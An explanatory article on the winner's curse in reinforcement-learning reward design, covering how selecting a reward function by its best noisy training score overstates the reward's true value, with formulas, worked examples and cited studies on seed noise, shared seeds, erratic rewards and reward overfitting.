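# Winner's curse when choosing reward functions by noisy reinforcement-learning results

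## What does it mean to choose a reward function by training agents on it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated robot arm at a table, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. Designers have to write the rule that computes the reward, called the reward function, and they commonly choose one by experiment. They train an agent with each of several candidate functions, measure how well each agent does the intended task, and keep the function that produced the best agent. But results vary a good deal between training runs, even with the same reward function. The best score is therefore due partly to a good reward function and partly to a lucky run, and it tends to be higher than the score from training with that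 function again, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

### Rewards and task metrics

An agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in every situation. In current systems, a neural network usually computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one attempt at the task. This sum usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Reinforcement-learning algorithms look for a policy with a high expected return, so the designer's wishes affect training only through the reward.

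The task metric, which is the designer's own measure of success, is often crude, such as 1 if the arm pressed the button and 0 if it did not. Training directly on it sometimes works. In harder tasks, an untrained agent moving more or less at random may make thousands of attempts without succeeding, and the zeros don't show which failures came close. Designers therefore write denser rewards, which add a little for moving the gripper towards the button, a little more for touching it, and so on. They mostly guess how much to add for each. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% reported that they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

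A reward that differs from the task metric can also produce better results on that metric. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gives a small example. An agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its score is the number of time steps on which it is not hungry. Drinking does not add to the score, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one penalized the agent 0.05 for each step on which it was hungry and thirsty but only 0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, which gave it a small incentive to drink. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst included an extra penalty for thirst, and results peaked sharply when that penalty was 0.04. Even in this toy world, the good rewards occupied a narrow region that few people would have found without trying many candidates.

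### The reward design problem

The same paper turned this trying-out into an optimization problem. In the notation of later work, it reads:

R* = argmax over R of E[F(A(R))]

R is a candidate reward function. A is the training procedure, which takes a reward function and returns a trained agent. It includes the learning algorithm, its settings, the environment and the length of training. F is the task metric, which gives the trained agent a number. E is the expectation, the average over everything random in the process, so E[F(A(R))] is the average result over all the training runs that R could produce under A. This average is the true value of R. "Argmax" selects the candidate with the highest true value, called R*.

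Singh and colleagues borrowed the word "fitness" from biology for F and applied it to the agent's whole lifetime of learning, whereas later work mostly applies it to the finished policy. Their original definition averages over the environments that an agent might face. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer version by Singh, Lewis and colleagues from the following year, writes the expectation in two layers, an outer one over environments and an inner one over the different histories that the same agent may go through in the same environment with the same reward. The average over histories matters most here. They estimated the double average by simulating many lifetimes per reward and taking the mean, and their published curves average 200 sampled environments. This was practical because simulating a lifetime on a small grid takes very little compute.

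Training a simulated robot takes far more computation, and researchers have tended to drop the averaging over training runs, sometimes from the formula as well. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had a large language model write reward functions as code, and stated the goal as maximizing F(A(R)), with no expectation. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which introduces a benchmark called BIRD for comparing methods of this family, restores the expectation. Without it, the objective has no fixed value, because each training run gives a different number.

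The formula has two limits. First, a reward has a true value only relative to a training procedure. Booth and colleagues call the combination of algorithm, settings and environment a learning context, and R* can differ between contexts. Second, F may be a poor measure of what the designer wants. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine of 67 learned policies for a simulated humanoid earned more than 75% of the target on the benchmark's own walking and crawling rewards, but human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. This problem is separate from the winner's curse, which arises even when F measures exactly what the designer wants.

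### One round of a reward search

Nobody can solve the problem by calculation, so designers search. They propose several candidate reward functions, train an agent on each, score the agents with the task metric, select the best candidate, revise it into new candidates, and repeat. The candidates can come from a person, an evolutionary algorithm that mutates and recombines older rewards, or a language model that reads the task description and the environment's source code. Many systems also check each candidate's code for errors before training an agent on it.

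*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reproduces one round of this loop from an actual run. The task, from a collection of simulated robot-arm problems called Meta-World, was to press a button. A language model wrote eight reward functions, A to H, and the search trained one policy on each for a million time steps with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The policy trained on A pressed the button in 89% of its test episodes, while the one trained on H never did. The search kept A and gave the language model a record of how A's components (for reaching, pressing and centring) had developed during training. The model used that record to write a revised version, A′. In the paper's main comparison, most searches run five such rounds and train one policy per candidate.

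Each of the eight scores measures one policy, trained once on one candidate reward. The 89-point gap between A and H probably reflects some real difference between those two rewards. But the scores cannot show whether policies trained on A would press the button 89% of the time on average over many trainings, or whether a lower-scoring candidate would overtake A on a second attempt.

### Why the same reward gives different results

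A computer generates random numbers from a chosen starting number, called the seed. Changing only the seed changes the course of a training run. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) studied the sources of this variation separately. They first controlled every source of randomness in deep Q-learning, an algorithm that learns to play video games from the screen image, so that repeated runs produced identical networks. Then they let one source vary at a time, trained five agents on the game Breakout in each condition, and tested every agent over 100 episodes.

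| What differed between the five runs | Standard deviation of final scores, relative to their mean |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Choice of stored experience for each learning step | 6.7% |
| Rounding in the graphics processor's arithmetic | 12.4% |
| Random exploratory actions | 16.9% |
| Randomness in the game itself | 37.7% |
| Initial weights of the network | 43.6% |

With only five runs per row, the estimates are rough and the order of the rows is unreliable. When Nagarajan and colleagues scored each run at its best moment instead of its end, the figure for the choice of stored experience rose from 6.7% to 21.5% because of a single exceptional network. The arithmetic row is still striking, because its five agents started from identical weights, in an identical game, with identical exploratory moves, and differed only in how the processor rounded its sums. The researchers' explanation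 is that an agent learns from experience its own policy generates, so a tiny difference in the weights eventually changes an action, which leads to different experience, which changes the weights further.

Fixing the random seed makes a training run repeatable, which helps with debugging, but the result still depends on luck because rerunning it only repeats the same random draw. Training all candidate rewards on one shared seed probably does not help much either. Different rewards make the agents' weights diverge from the first updates, and after that the same random numbers are used in different situations.

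Testing also adds noise. If a policy succeeds in eight of ten test episodes, the designer records F = 0.8, but for a policy whose real success rate is 80%, the standard deviation of the measured rate over ten episodes is about 13 percentage points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 10). With a hundred episodes, it falls to 4 points. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports the same problem on a physical robot, a low-cost arm that learns by imitating people rather than from rewards. The researchers ran the same trained network twice on the same ten object placements, twelve times over, and found that its score varied between runs. They also trained each method on several seeds. With one method, the differences between seeds were no larger than testing noise could explain; with another, the seeds differed in whether the arm started to move at all. The share of the noise that comes from training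 rather than testing therefore varies by method.

The search score of a candidate therefore has three parts:

search score = true value + training luck + evaluation luck

Training luck is the difference between the policy this run produced and the average policy the reward produces. Evaluation luck is the difference between the test result of the run's policy and its true success rate. More test episodes reduce evaluation luck but not training luck. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning in the later stages of model training, warns against confusing these two with each other or with a third quantity, the variation in score between checkpoints of a single run. Measuring how much a reward's results vary requires independent runs with different seeds. The standard deviation across such runs is the seed noise, σ, which was about 0.05, or five percentage points,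 in the guide's experiments.

One run is thus a single draw from a distribution, but the formula uses the distribution's mean, which can be very different. For example, half of all runs with a reward function might produce a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, and the other half a policy that never succeeds. The reward function's true value is then 45%, but no single run will give a result close to that.

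Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained a language model to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. They trained it once with a reward for correct decisions and once with a bonus when the decision depended on the model's own written reasoning. On their accuracy measure, the model scored 0.536 before this training, 0.520 after training with the first reward, and 0.549 after training with the second. They repeated one of the objectives on several seeds, found that the differences lay within the variation between runs, and declined to rank the rewards.

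Because of that variation, luck partly determines which candidate scores highest in a search. The winner's curse is the tendency of the top scorer in a noisy contest to have a score above its true value, because picking the highest score selects for good luck as well as merit. If eight people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is a 78% chance that at least one of them gets seven or more heads, but the best guess for that person's next ten tosses is still five heads.

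### Keeping the policy or keeping the reward

After each training run in a search, the designer has a trained policy and the reward function used to train it. How misleading the winning score is depends on which of the two the designer plans to use.

Suppose that policies trained with a certain reward succeed 60% of the time on average, but one lucky training run produces a policy with a true success rate of 80%. That policy then passes nine of its ten test episodes, so its search score is 90%. A designer who installs this policy in a robot can expect 80% success under the test conditions, because the training luck is preserved in the network's weights. The score overstates the policy's success rate by 10 points because of evaluation luck, which a second, longer test would reveal with little effort. Someone who uses the reward to train a new policy loses both kinds of luck and should expect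 60% success, so the score overstates the reward's value by 30 points.

Choosing the best of several training runs, even if it was lucky, is sound engineering when the goal is a policy to use. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) train robot arms in simulation to insert pegs and assemble furniture, with one reward function for all tasks, and then transfer the skill to a real arm. Different seeds produced substantially different behaviours. Some policies for the peg task learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again, which works in simulation but tends to fail on hardware, where timing is less exact. So the team trains several policies on different seeds, measures each one's success rate with random errors added to its actions, and keeps the policy with the highest rate. They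 report that this test correlates well with performance on the real robot. Because every seed used the same reward, the selection gives no information about the reward, and a reader who trained once with the published reward would have no reason to expect the selected policy's results.

Researchers publish rewards as code, other teams use them to train new robots or compare new algorithms, and a designer may want to retrain after changing the simulator. The search loop also reuses rewards. The language model built A′ from A because of the score of one policy trained on A, and A′ was then tested in a new training run. Some searches start training each new candidate from the weights of the best policy so far, which carries forward part of the luck from earlier training. The score then describes the reward together with the starting policy, not the reward alone as someone training from scratch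 would use it.

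## How much does the winning reward's score overstate its value?

The winner of a reward search has usually been lucky. The amount of luck depends on the number of reward candidates the designer compares (K), the number of training runs each candidate gets (n), the seed noise (σ), and the standard deviation of the candidates' true values (s). Suppose a designer has sixteen rewards for a robot-arm task, with σ = 0.15, or 15 percentage points of success, and s = 0.05. Two runs of the same reward then typically differ by more than the true values of two rewards do. If the designer trains one agent per reward, the best score will beat the batch average by about 28 points, and about 25 of those points will be due to luck.

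### Dividing the lead into merit and luck

The result comes from the study of business decisions. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a manager who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculated the size of this effect for a loop that scores a batch of candidates and keeps the best. Their candidates are instructions that language models rewrite for themselves, and the noise comes from scoring each instruction on a small set of questions. The same algebra applies to rewards if training runs replace the questions.

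It starts from the mean score of a candidate over its n runs:

measured mean = true value + noise

Averaging n independent runs cuts the standard deviation of the noise from σ to σ/√n. We assume for now that the true values and the noise are both normally distributed (bell curves) and that σ is the same for every candidate. The variances of independent quantities add, so the measured means have a standard deviation of √(s² + σ²/n). With one run per candidate, this is √(0.0025 + 0.0225), or 0.158, about three times the standard deviation of the true values.

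How far the winner stands above the batch depends on κ (kappa), the average value of the largest of K random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For sixteen draws, κ is 1.77. The winner's measured mean is therefore, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the batch average:

measured lead = κ√(s² + σ²/n)

In the example this is 1.77 × 0.158, or 0.28. To see how much of it is merit, note that when the sum of two independent normal quantities comes out above its average, each contributes to the excess, on average, in proportion to its variance. The true value has variance s² and the noise has variance σ²/n, so

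real share of the lead = s² / (s² + σ²/n)

With one run each, the real share is 0.0025/0.025, or one tenth. The winner is really about 0.03 better than the average candidate, and the rest of its lead is overstatement:

overstatement = κ(σ²/n) / √(s² + σ²/n)

If the true values in the batch average 0.50, the designer will see a winning score of about 0.78, and retraining with the winning reward on fresh seeds will give about 0.53. More runs per candidate improve matters, though slowly:

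| Runs per candidate | Measured lead | Real share | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.279 | 10% | 0.028 | 0.251 |
| 5 | 0.148 | 36% | 0.053 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 53% | 0.064 | 0.058 |
| 20 | 0.106 | 69% | 0.073 | 0.033 |

The table gives averages over many imagined searches. Across searches with single runs, the overstatement would average 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Hu and Tang point out that animal breeders have an equation of the same form, in which the offspring of the best animals keep only the heritable share of their parents' lead.

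As the number of runs increases, the winner's measured lead shrinks but its real lead grows. If a designer repeats a search with more seeds and the new winner has a smaller measured lead, it is probably a better reward than the first winner.

The formulas require s and σ separately, and a designer cannot estimate them separately from a batch of single runs. Suppose the two numbers were swapped, so that the true values had a spread of 0.15 and the seed noise was 0.05. The sixteen scores would still have a standard deviation of 0.158, and the winner would still have a measured lead of 0.28, but nine tenths of that lead would be real. The designer can distinguish these situations only by running the same candidates repeatedly.

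### Why unbiased scores have a biased maximum

Each score in the batch is unbiased. If the designer trained on candidate 7 many times, its scores would average out to its true value, and the same is true of the other fifteen candidates. Surprisingly, choosing the highest of these sixteen unbiased scores gives one that is biased upward.

The average for candidate 7 includes all its bad runs, which the designer never reports. Candidate 7 wins mostly when its score comes out high, so its average score over those wins is above its true value. Smith and Winkler describe the mistake as one of conditioning, in a passage that a reader quotes under an online explainer, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the person making the decision knows only the estimates and has to infer the true values.

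A short proof shows that the effect does not depend on bell curves. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out as a pair of inequalities. Let W be the candidate with the highest score and B the candidate with the highest true value. Then

score(W) − value(W) ≥ score(W) − value(B) ≥ score(B) − value(B)

The left inequality holds because B's true value is at least as high as W's, and the right one because W's score is at least as high as B's. The last expression averages zero over all the ways the training runs could have turned out, because luck doesn't affect which candidate is B and B's score is unbiased. The overstatement on the left therefore averages zero or more. The proof doesn't assume equal or independent noise. It also doesn't give the size of the overstatement, which is why the normal model is useful.

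Reinforcement-learning researchers meet the same problem when they tune an algorithm's settings, such as the size of its learning steps. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, call it maximization bias and give the example of 100 or 1,000 settings that are all equally good. The more of them a researcher tries, the higher the best measured result, even though the algorithm has not changed. If a reward search kept proposing equally good rewards, its best measured result would rise in the same way.

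### The effect of more candidates and more runs

The number of candidates, K, affects the formulas only through κ, which rises quickly at first and then slowly. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, 1.77 for sixteen and about 2 for thirty. A common approximation, √(2 ln K), is accurate only when K is very large. Hu and Tang note that it gives a far too high value of 1.67 for four candidates.

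The measured lead, the real lead and the overstatement are all proportional to κ, so a larger batch raises them in the same proportion. In the example, with one run each, going from four candidates to sixteen raises the overstatement from 0.15 to 0.25 and the real lead from 0.016 to 0.028. The real lead is one tenth of the measured lead in both cases. Trying more rewards therefore finds better ones on average, but the score exaggerates the improvement by the same factor whatever the batch size.

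Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much the best score overstates performance when runs differ only in their random seed, so the winner is chosen by luck. The study drew on a collection of 2,047 datasets and concerned prediction from tabular data, not reinforcement learning. Reporting the best of ten seeds for the same model raised its AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, by 0.045 on average. The inflation appeared in 92% of datasets and disappeared once a dataset had about 5,000 rows, because more data made each score less noisy. In a reward search, more test episodes would not remove the inflation, because the scores would still depend on luck in training.

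How much extra runs help depends on how σ²/n compares with s². When σ²/n is much larger, noise dominates and the overstatement shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so four times as many runs halve it. When σ²/n is much smaller, true differences dominate and the overstatement shrinks roughly as 1/n. The two variances are equal at n = σ²/s², where true differences and noise contribute equally to the winner's lead. Reaching that point takes nine runs per candidate in the example, or two or three if s were 0.10.

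A designer who knows σ but not s can still calculate an upper bound on the overstatement. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) proved in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* that selection bias is largest when all candidates have the same true value. Under the normal model, the overstatement in that case is κσ/√n, or 0.26 for sixteen candidates with one run each. The overstatement in the example is only slightly lower, at 0.25, because the true differences are too small to reduce it much.

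### An inflated report and a worse reward

Selecting a reward by noisy scores makes the reported score too high and sometimes leads the designer to keep a reward that is worse than another one in the batch. These problems need different remedies, and one can be severe while the other is slight.

In the example, the truly best of sixteen candidates has an average real lead of κs, or 0.088. With one run each, the designer's winner has a real lead of 0.028, which is 0.060 short of the best. The shortfall is 0.036 with five runs each and 0.024 with ten. So with one run each, the reported score overstates the winner's value by 25 points, while the winner is 6 points worse than the best candidate. On average, the winner is still better than a reward picked at random, which would have no lead.

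When candidates are close in value, noise leads more reliably to an overstated score than to a bad choice. If all the candidates were equally good, the overstatement would be largest and the choice would do no harm. If they were very far apart, both the overstatement and the loss from a wrong choice would be small. In the normal model, that loss is greatest when s is about 0.79σ/√n, where it reaches 0.30κσ/√n, less than a third of the greatest possible overstatement.

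Smith and Winkler simulated a smaller case, with three options whose true values are −Δ, 0 and Δ, and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error that had made their original article understate the disappointment. In the corrected results, when the options are equal, the winning estimate is 0.85 too high on average, and the choice is a one-in-three guess. When Δ is 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, but the winning estimate is still 0.54 too high (the original figure was 0.22). Both problems nearly vanish only when Δ reaches 3, with 98% correct choices and an overstatement of 0.07. A designer can therefore be fairly sure of having picked the right reward and still badly overestimate its value.

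Retraining with the winning reward on fresh seeds corrects its overstated score, but it can't fix a wrong choice of reward. Patterson and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence. A researcher might select a setting on ten runs and then evaluate it on a hundred. This gives a precise, unbiased estimate for that setting, but the first round may have discarded a better one, and the narrow error bars don't account for that possibility.

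Shrinking the scores does not change the choice either, as long as every candidate has the same seed noise and the same number of runs. Multiplying each candidate's lead by the real share moves all the scores towards the batch average but keeps their order. The top scorer is still the best bet, but the designer has to expect less of it. If some candidates' scores are noisier than others, the top scorer may not be the best bet.

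### Candidates trained on the same seeds

So far we have assumed that each candidate's luck is independent. But many searches train every candidate on the same seed or the same few seeds, so some of the luck may be common to the whole batch. For example, the seed might determine where objects start, and easy starting positions could raise every candidate's score.

Ben-Haim's notes reproduce an example from Smith and Winkler in which two options have equal true values, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the decision maker will pick an option with a too-high estimate. If the errors are always identical, the chance is 50%, and the winning estimate is right on average because an error shared by both options doesn't affect which one is chosen.

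Hu and Tang's model covers the cases in between by splitting the noise into an error shared by the whole batch and one specific to each candidate. If any two candidates' errors on the same seed have correlation ρ, the shared error has variance ρσ²/n and the candidate-specific error has variance (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Only the candidate-specific error affects which candidate wins, so its variance replaces σ²/n in the formulas for the lead and the real share.

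With ρ at 0.9, one run of each reward on a shared seed would let the designer compare the sixteen rewards as well as ten independent runs of each would. The average overstatement would fall from 0.25 to 0.06. But the ranking would be far more trustworthy than the winner's score, which would still include the error common to all sixteen, with a standard deviation of 0.14. This error arises because an easy or hard seed shifts all the scores together, so adding more candidates would not reveal which kind of seed it was.

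The common error averages zero across many possible seeds, so it makes the reported level unreliable without biasing it. That can change if a search uses the same seeds every round and a language model revises the rewards in response to the results, because the revisions may become tailored to those seeds. Hu and Tang mention the equivalent risk with reused test questions. The common error also doesn't cancel when a designer compares a new candidate, trained on one seed, with an incumbent (the best reward found so far) whose score came from another.

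All this matters only if runs that share a seed have similar luck. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found that they did in a simulated economy where a government agent learns to set taxes for 100 households that are also learning. Sharma trained the system with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds under three government objectives, and compared national output and wealth inequality. The correlations between paired runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Sharma tentatively suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the training settles into, and that the basic income then makes only local adjustments.

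Runs of different reward candidates that share a seed may be less correlated than Sharma's pairs, in which the government pursued the same objective in both runs and had one extra policy instrument in one of them. Two rewards that a language model has written from scratch differ far more, so their runs may soon diverge. High correlation is plausible when the starting conditions decide most of the outcome, for instance when a random layout makes the task easy or hard throughout training, or when the candidates are small revisions of one reward. It is less plausible when most of the random variation comes from what the agent happens to find while exploring. Sharma notes that the correlation can be zero, in which case sharing seeds neither helps nor hurts, or negative, in which case it makes comparisons worse.

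How the code uses seeds also matters. Patterson and colleagues describe an experiment in which one global seed feeds every random choice in the program. Two agents with networks of different sizes use different quantities of random numbers to set their initial weights, so the environment then draws different starting positions for them, even though both runs use seed 0. Giving the agent and the environment separate seeds lets both agents start from the same positions. Even then, the value of ρ can't be assumed. A designer can get a rough estimate by training two of the candidates on the same dozen or so seeds and correlating the results.

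### Where the normal model goes wrong

The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which has no upper limit, but success rates cannot exceed 100%. If the batch in the example had an average true value of 0.85, the formula would predict a winning score of 1.13. In reality, several candidates would tie at or near 1.00, and the winning score could overstate the reward's true value by at most the difference between that value and 1.00. The cap therefore reduces the overstatement but makes it harder to choose the best reward, because tied scores don't show which candidate is better.

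Limits on the range of scores can also hide noise. Patterson and colleagues show this with Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They ended each attempt after 200, 500 or 10,000 steps. The short limits cut off the worst results, which made the algorithm look better and much more consistent than it was. A designer who estimates σ from scores cut off this way will get too low a figure, and the formula will then underestimate how much the winning reward's score overstates its value.

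The formula's error is larger when results are lopsided, because rare successes inflate the winning score much more than rare failures do, yet the standard deviation can be the same for both. Suppose sixteen equally good rewards get one run each, and every run either succeeds completely or fails completely. If 5% of runs succeed, σ is 0.22 and the formula predicts an overstatement of 0.39. The chance that at least one of the sixteen runs succeeds is 56%, so the winning score averages 0.56 against a true value of 0.05, an overstatement of 0.51. If 95% of runs succeed, σ and the predicted overstatement are unchanged, but the winner almost always scores 1.00 and the actual overstatement is 0.05.

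Skewed results do occur in practice. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents on Mountain Car with deep Q-learning. Most ended with a return near −450 and a smaller group near −250, so the mean of about −425 described hardly any of them. On another test problem, about one run in twenty went badly wrong. At that rate, ten runs have about a 60% chance of including no failures, in which case the designer will both overestimate the mean and underestimate the noise. Averaging over more runs brings the distribution of a candidate's mean closer to a bell curve, but a reward with heavily skewed results needs many runs.

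The true values may not follow a bell curve either. Hu and Tang list heavy-tailed true values and unequal noise among what their model leaves out. If no run's score can differ from its reward's true value by more than b, and the best reward's true value is more than 2b above the next best, noise cannot change the winner and the selection bias is zero. De la Pena and colleagues use this as the limiting case of a decisive leader.

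Reward searches often produce a different pattern, in which many rewards fail and a few work. Suppose that twelve of the sixteen rewards never teach the task and always score zero, while the other four have true values around 0.60, again with a spread of 0.05 and a seed noise of 0.15. With one run each, the winner will score about 0.76 and have a true value of about 0.62. About three-quarters of its lead over the batch average is real, but nearly all of that real lead comes from beating rewards that do not work. About nine tenths of its lead over the average of the four working rewards is luck.

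## Why does noisy selection favour brittle rewards?

The formulas so far have given every reward candidate the same seed noise, which makes the top scorer still the best choice even though its score is inflated. But some rewards produce much more variable results than others. The highest score then tends to come from one of the variable rewards, and keeping that reward can be worse than picking one at random. When a search trains each candidate only once, an erratic reward can win with a single very good run, and its bad runs go unreported.

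The pattern appears on a small scale in Mendi and Bent's experiments on when an assistant should speak up. They trained a language model three times with each of two rewards and measured how much its decisions depended on its own written reasoning. The reward for correct decisions gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. The reward with a bonus for relying on the reasoning gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The best runs tie at 0.110, so anyone comparing only those would have missed the difference between the averages, which are 0.029 and 0.084. Three runs per reward are too few to be sure that one reward is noisier.

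### Steady and erratic rewards

Suppose a search compares sixteen rewards. Eight are steady and score 0.70 in every run. The other eight are erratic and score 1.00 in half their runs and 0.10 in the rest, so their true value is 0.55. If each reward gets one run, a steady reward can win only if all eight erratic ones have a bad run, which has a probability of 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. In the other 99.6% of searches, the designer keeps an erratic reward and reports a score of 1.00. Training with it again gives 0.55 on average, 0.15 less than any steady reward.

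Averaging over several seeds helps less than one might expect:

| Seeds per candidate | Good runs an erratic reward needs to beat 0.70 | Chance that a given erratic reward does so | Chance that an erratic reward wins the search | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 99.6% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 81% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 78% | 0.58 |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 38% | 0.64 |
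| 50 | 34 | 0.8% | 6% | 0.69 |

A reward picked at random from the sixteen would have an average true value of 0.625. Training ten agents per candidate, 160 in total, and keeping the top-scoring reward therefore does worse than picking at random.

The decline is slow because the steady rewards' advantage of 0.15 is small compared with the erratic rewards' seed noise of 0.45. Averaging over 20 seeds cuts that noise to 0.10, but an erratic reward still overtakes the steady ones if its average is more than 1.5 standard deviations above its expected value, and any of the eight erratic rewards could do this. Going from five seeds to ten makes almost no difference, partly because the number of good runs must be a whole number. An erratic reward overtakes the steady ones when more than two thirds of its runs are good, which takes four good runs out of five (80%) but only seven out of ten (70%).

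The equal-noise formula doesn't account for differences in noise between rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) splits the variance in results under rewards written by a language model into the variance between rewards (s² in the notation used here) and the average variance between training runs of the same reward (the average of σ²). This split is correct for any batch. In the example, the split gives s = 0.075 and a typical σ of 0.32, from which the equal-noise formula predicts a true value of about 0.66 for the winner of a single-run search. The actual figure is 0.55. The prediction is too high because it applies the average noise to every candidate, when half of them carry all the noise.

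Real training runs can split almost as sharply as those in the example. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports ten runs of an agent that learns when to click and when to stop. In the hardest setting, about 40% of the runs ended near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. A standard test for more than one cluster gave only weak evidence of a split (p = 0.07), but a two-cluster model fitted the scores clearly better than a one-cluster model.

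Variability helps a reward win only if its good runs outscore the other rewards. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) describes 40 runs of one agent on a simulated walking task. Most runs gave similar results, but several failed early, and most of those never recovered. Suppose a reward scores 0.70 in nine runs out of ten and zero in the tenth. Despite its substantial seed noise, it can never beat a reward that always scores 0.70. If its successful runs scored 0.75, it would usually win a single-run search, even though its true value would be 0.675.

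### Allowing for unequal noise

In the example, a score of 1.00 counts against a reward, because only the erratic rewards can produce it. In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) used the same reasoning to argue that the people with the most extreme success may not be the most able.

A designer who knows how noisy each candidate is can correct for it by shrinking each score towards the batch average, using a real share calculated from that candidate's own noise, and then choosing the highest shrunken score. Smith and Winkler's hierarchical Bayesian analysis produces estimates of this kind. Because the candidates differ in noise, shrinking changes their order. The steady rewards have no noise and stay at 0.70, while an erratic reward that scores 1.00 in a single run has a real share of 3% and shrinks to 0.635.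 For every number of seeds in the table, the designer would choose an erratic reward in about 1% of searches or fewer.

*Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) models a choice among options whose hidden values are drawn from the same distribution. The decision maker sees each value with normal noise of a known size. When the noise levels differ, taking the highest score can be arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, a handful of options are very noisy and the rest have no noise, so the highest score almost always belongs to a noisy option, and the winner is worth little more than a random pick. Subtracting a penalty proportional to the noise does not reliably fix this, because a small penalty leaves the noisiest options ranked highest, while a large one also lowers the ranking of good options with moderate noise. A cruder rule has a guarantee,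 provided enough options have little noise. It discards a randomly chosen fraction of the options, starting with the noisiest, and takes the highest score among the rest. The decision maker needs to know only the order of the noise levels.

The worst case in that proof requires the best option to be worth many times the average. When options are scored by success rate, this can happen only if most candidates fail. The model also assumes that noisy options are no worse on average than quiet ones, so choosing among the noisy ones wastes the search but does no further harm. In the steady and erratic example, selection does worse than a random choice because the noisy rewards are also worse on average.

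In practice, noisy candidates may be better or worse than steady ones. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) measured how much results varied across random seeds for many settings of four algorithms that learn to reach goals from recorded data. For two of the algorithms, the more successful settings were often the more variable ones, so simply favouring steady candidates would have discarded some of the best settings. For a third, the more successful settings were less variable in two of the environments. The noise was small throughout, with average variances of 0.001 to 0.006, or standard deviations of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points.

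It is also hard to tell how noisy a candidate is from the runs used to select it. With five seeds per candidate, there is a 22% chance that at least one of the eight erratic rewards has a good run on every seed. That reward would win with a score of 1.00 and look perfectly steady.

### Rewards that suit only one learning context

A reward can also be brittle in another sense: it may give reliably good results with one algorithm and reliably bad ones with another. Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting. Let D₁ be the learning context or contexts (algorithm, settings and environment) in which the designer tested the rewards, and D the wider range of contexts in which someone might use them. Reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

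average task metric of r₁ over D₁ > average task metric of r₂ over D₁

average task metric of r₁ over D < average task metric of r₂ over D

They adapted the definition from ordinary machine learning, where a model can fit its training examples well and do badly on new ones. Here the reward replaces the model, and learning contexts replace the examples. Both inequalities compare averages over training runs, so a reward does not count as overfit just because it had a lucky run.

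The researchers tested for overfitting in a version of the hungry-and-thirsty gridworld from *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. An episode lasts 200 steps. On each step the agent can move, eat or drink, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and each number takes one of nine values between −1 and 1. The researchers excluded rewards that would obviously teach the agent to stay by the water and drink, leaving 5,196. They trained ten agents with each reward using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. The score was the total number of steps without hunger across all 2,000 training episodes, so rewards that taught the task sooner scored higher.

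They then changed one setting at a time and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. τ was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from 0.25 to 0.05 gave a τ of 0.11. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.12 means that two rewards keep their order 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

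Training neural networks with thousands of rewards was too slow, so they compared algorithms using 107 rewards written by human experts. They trained ten agents with each reward under Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN). τ between PPO and A2C was 0.25, and both did best with the plain task metric as the reward. For each of the other five pairs, τ was between −0.08 and 0.13, and the two algorithms had different best rewards.

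### How much of the disagreement is noise?

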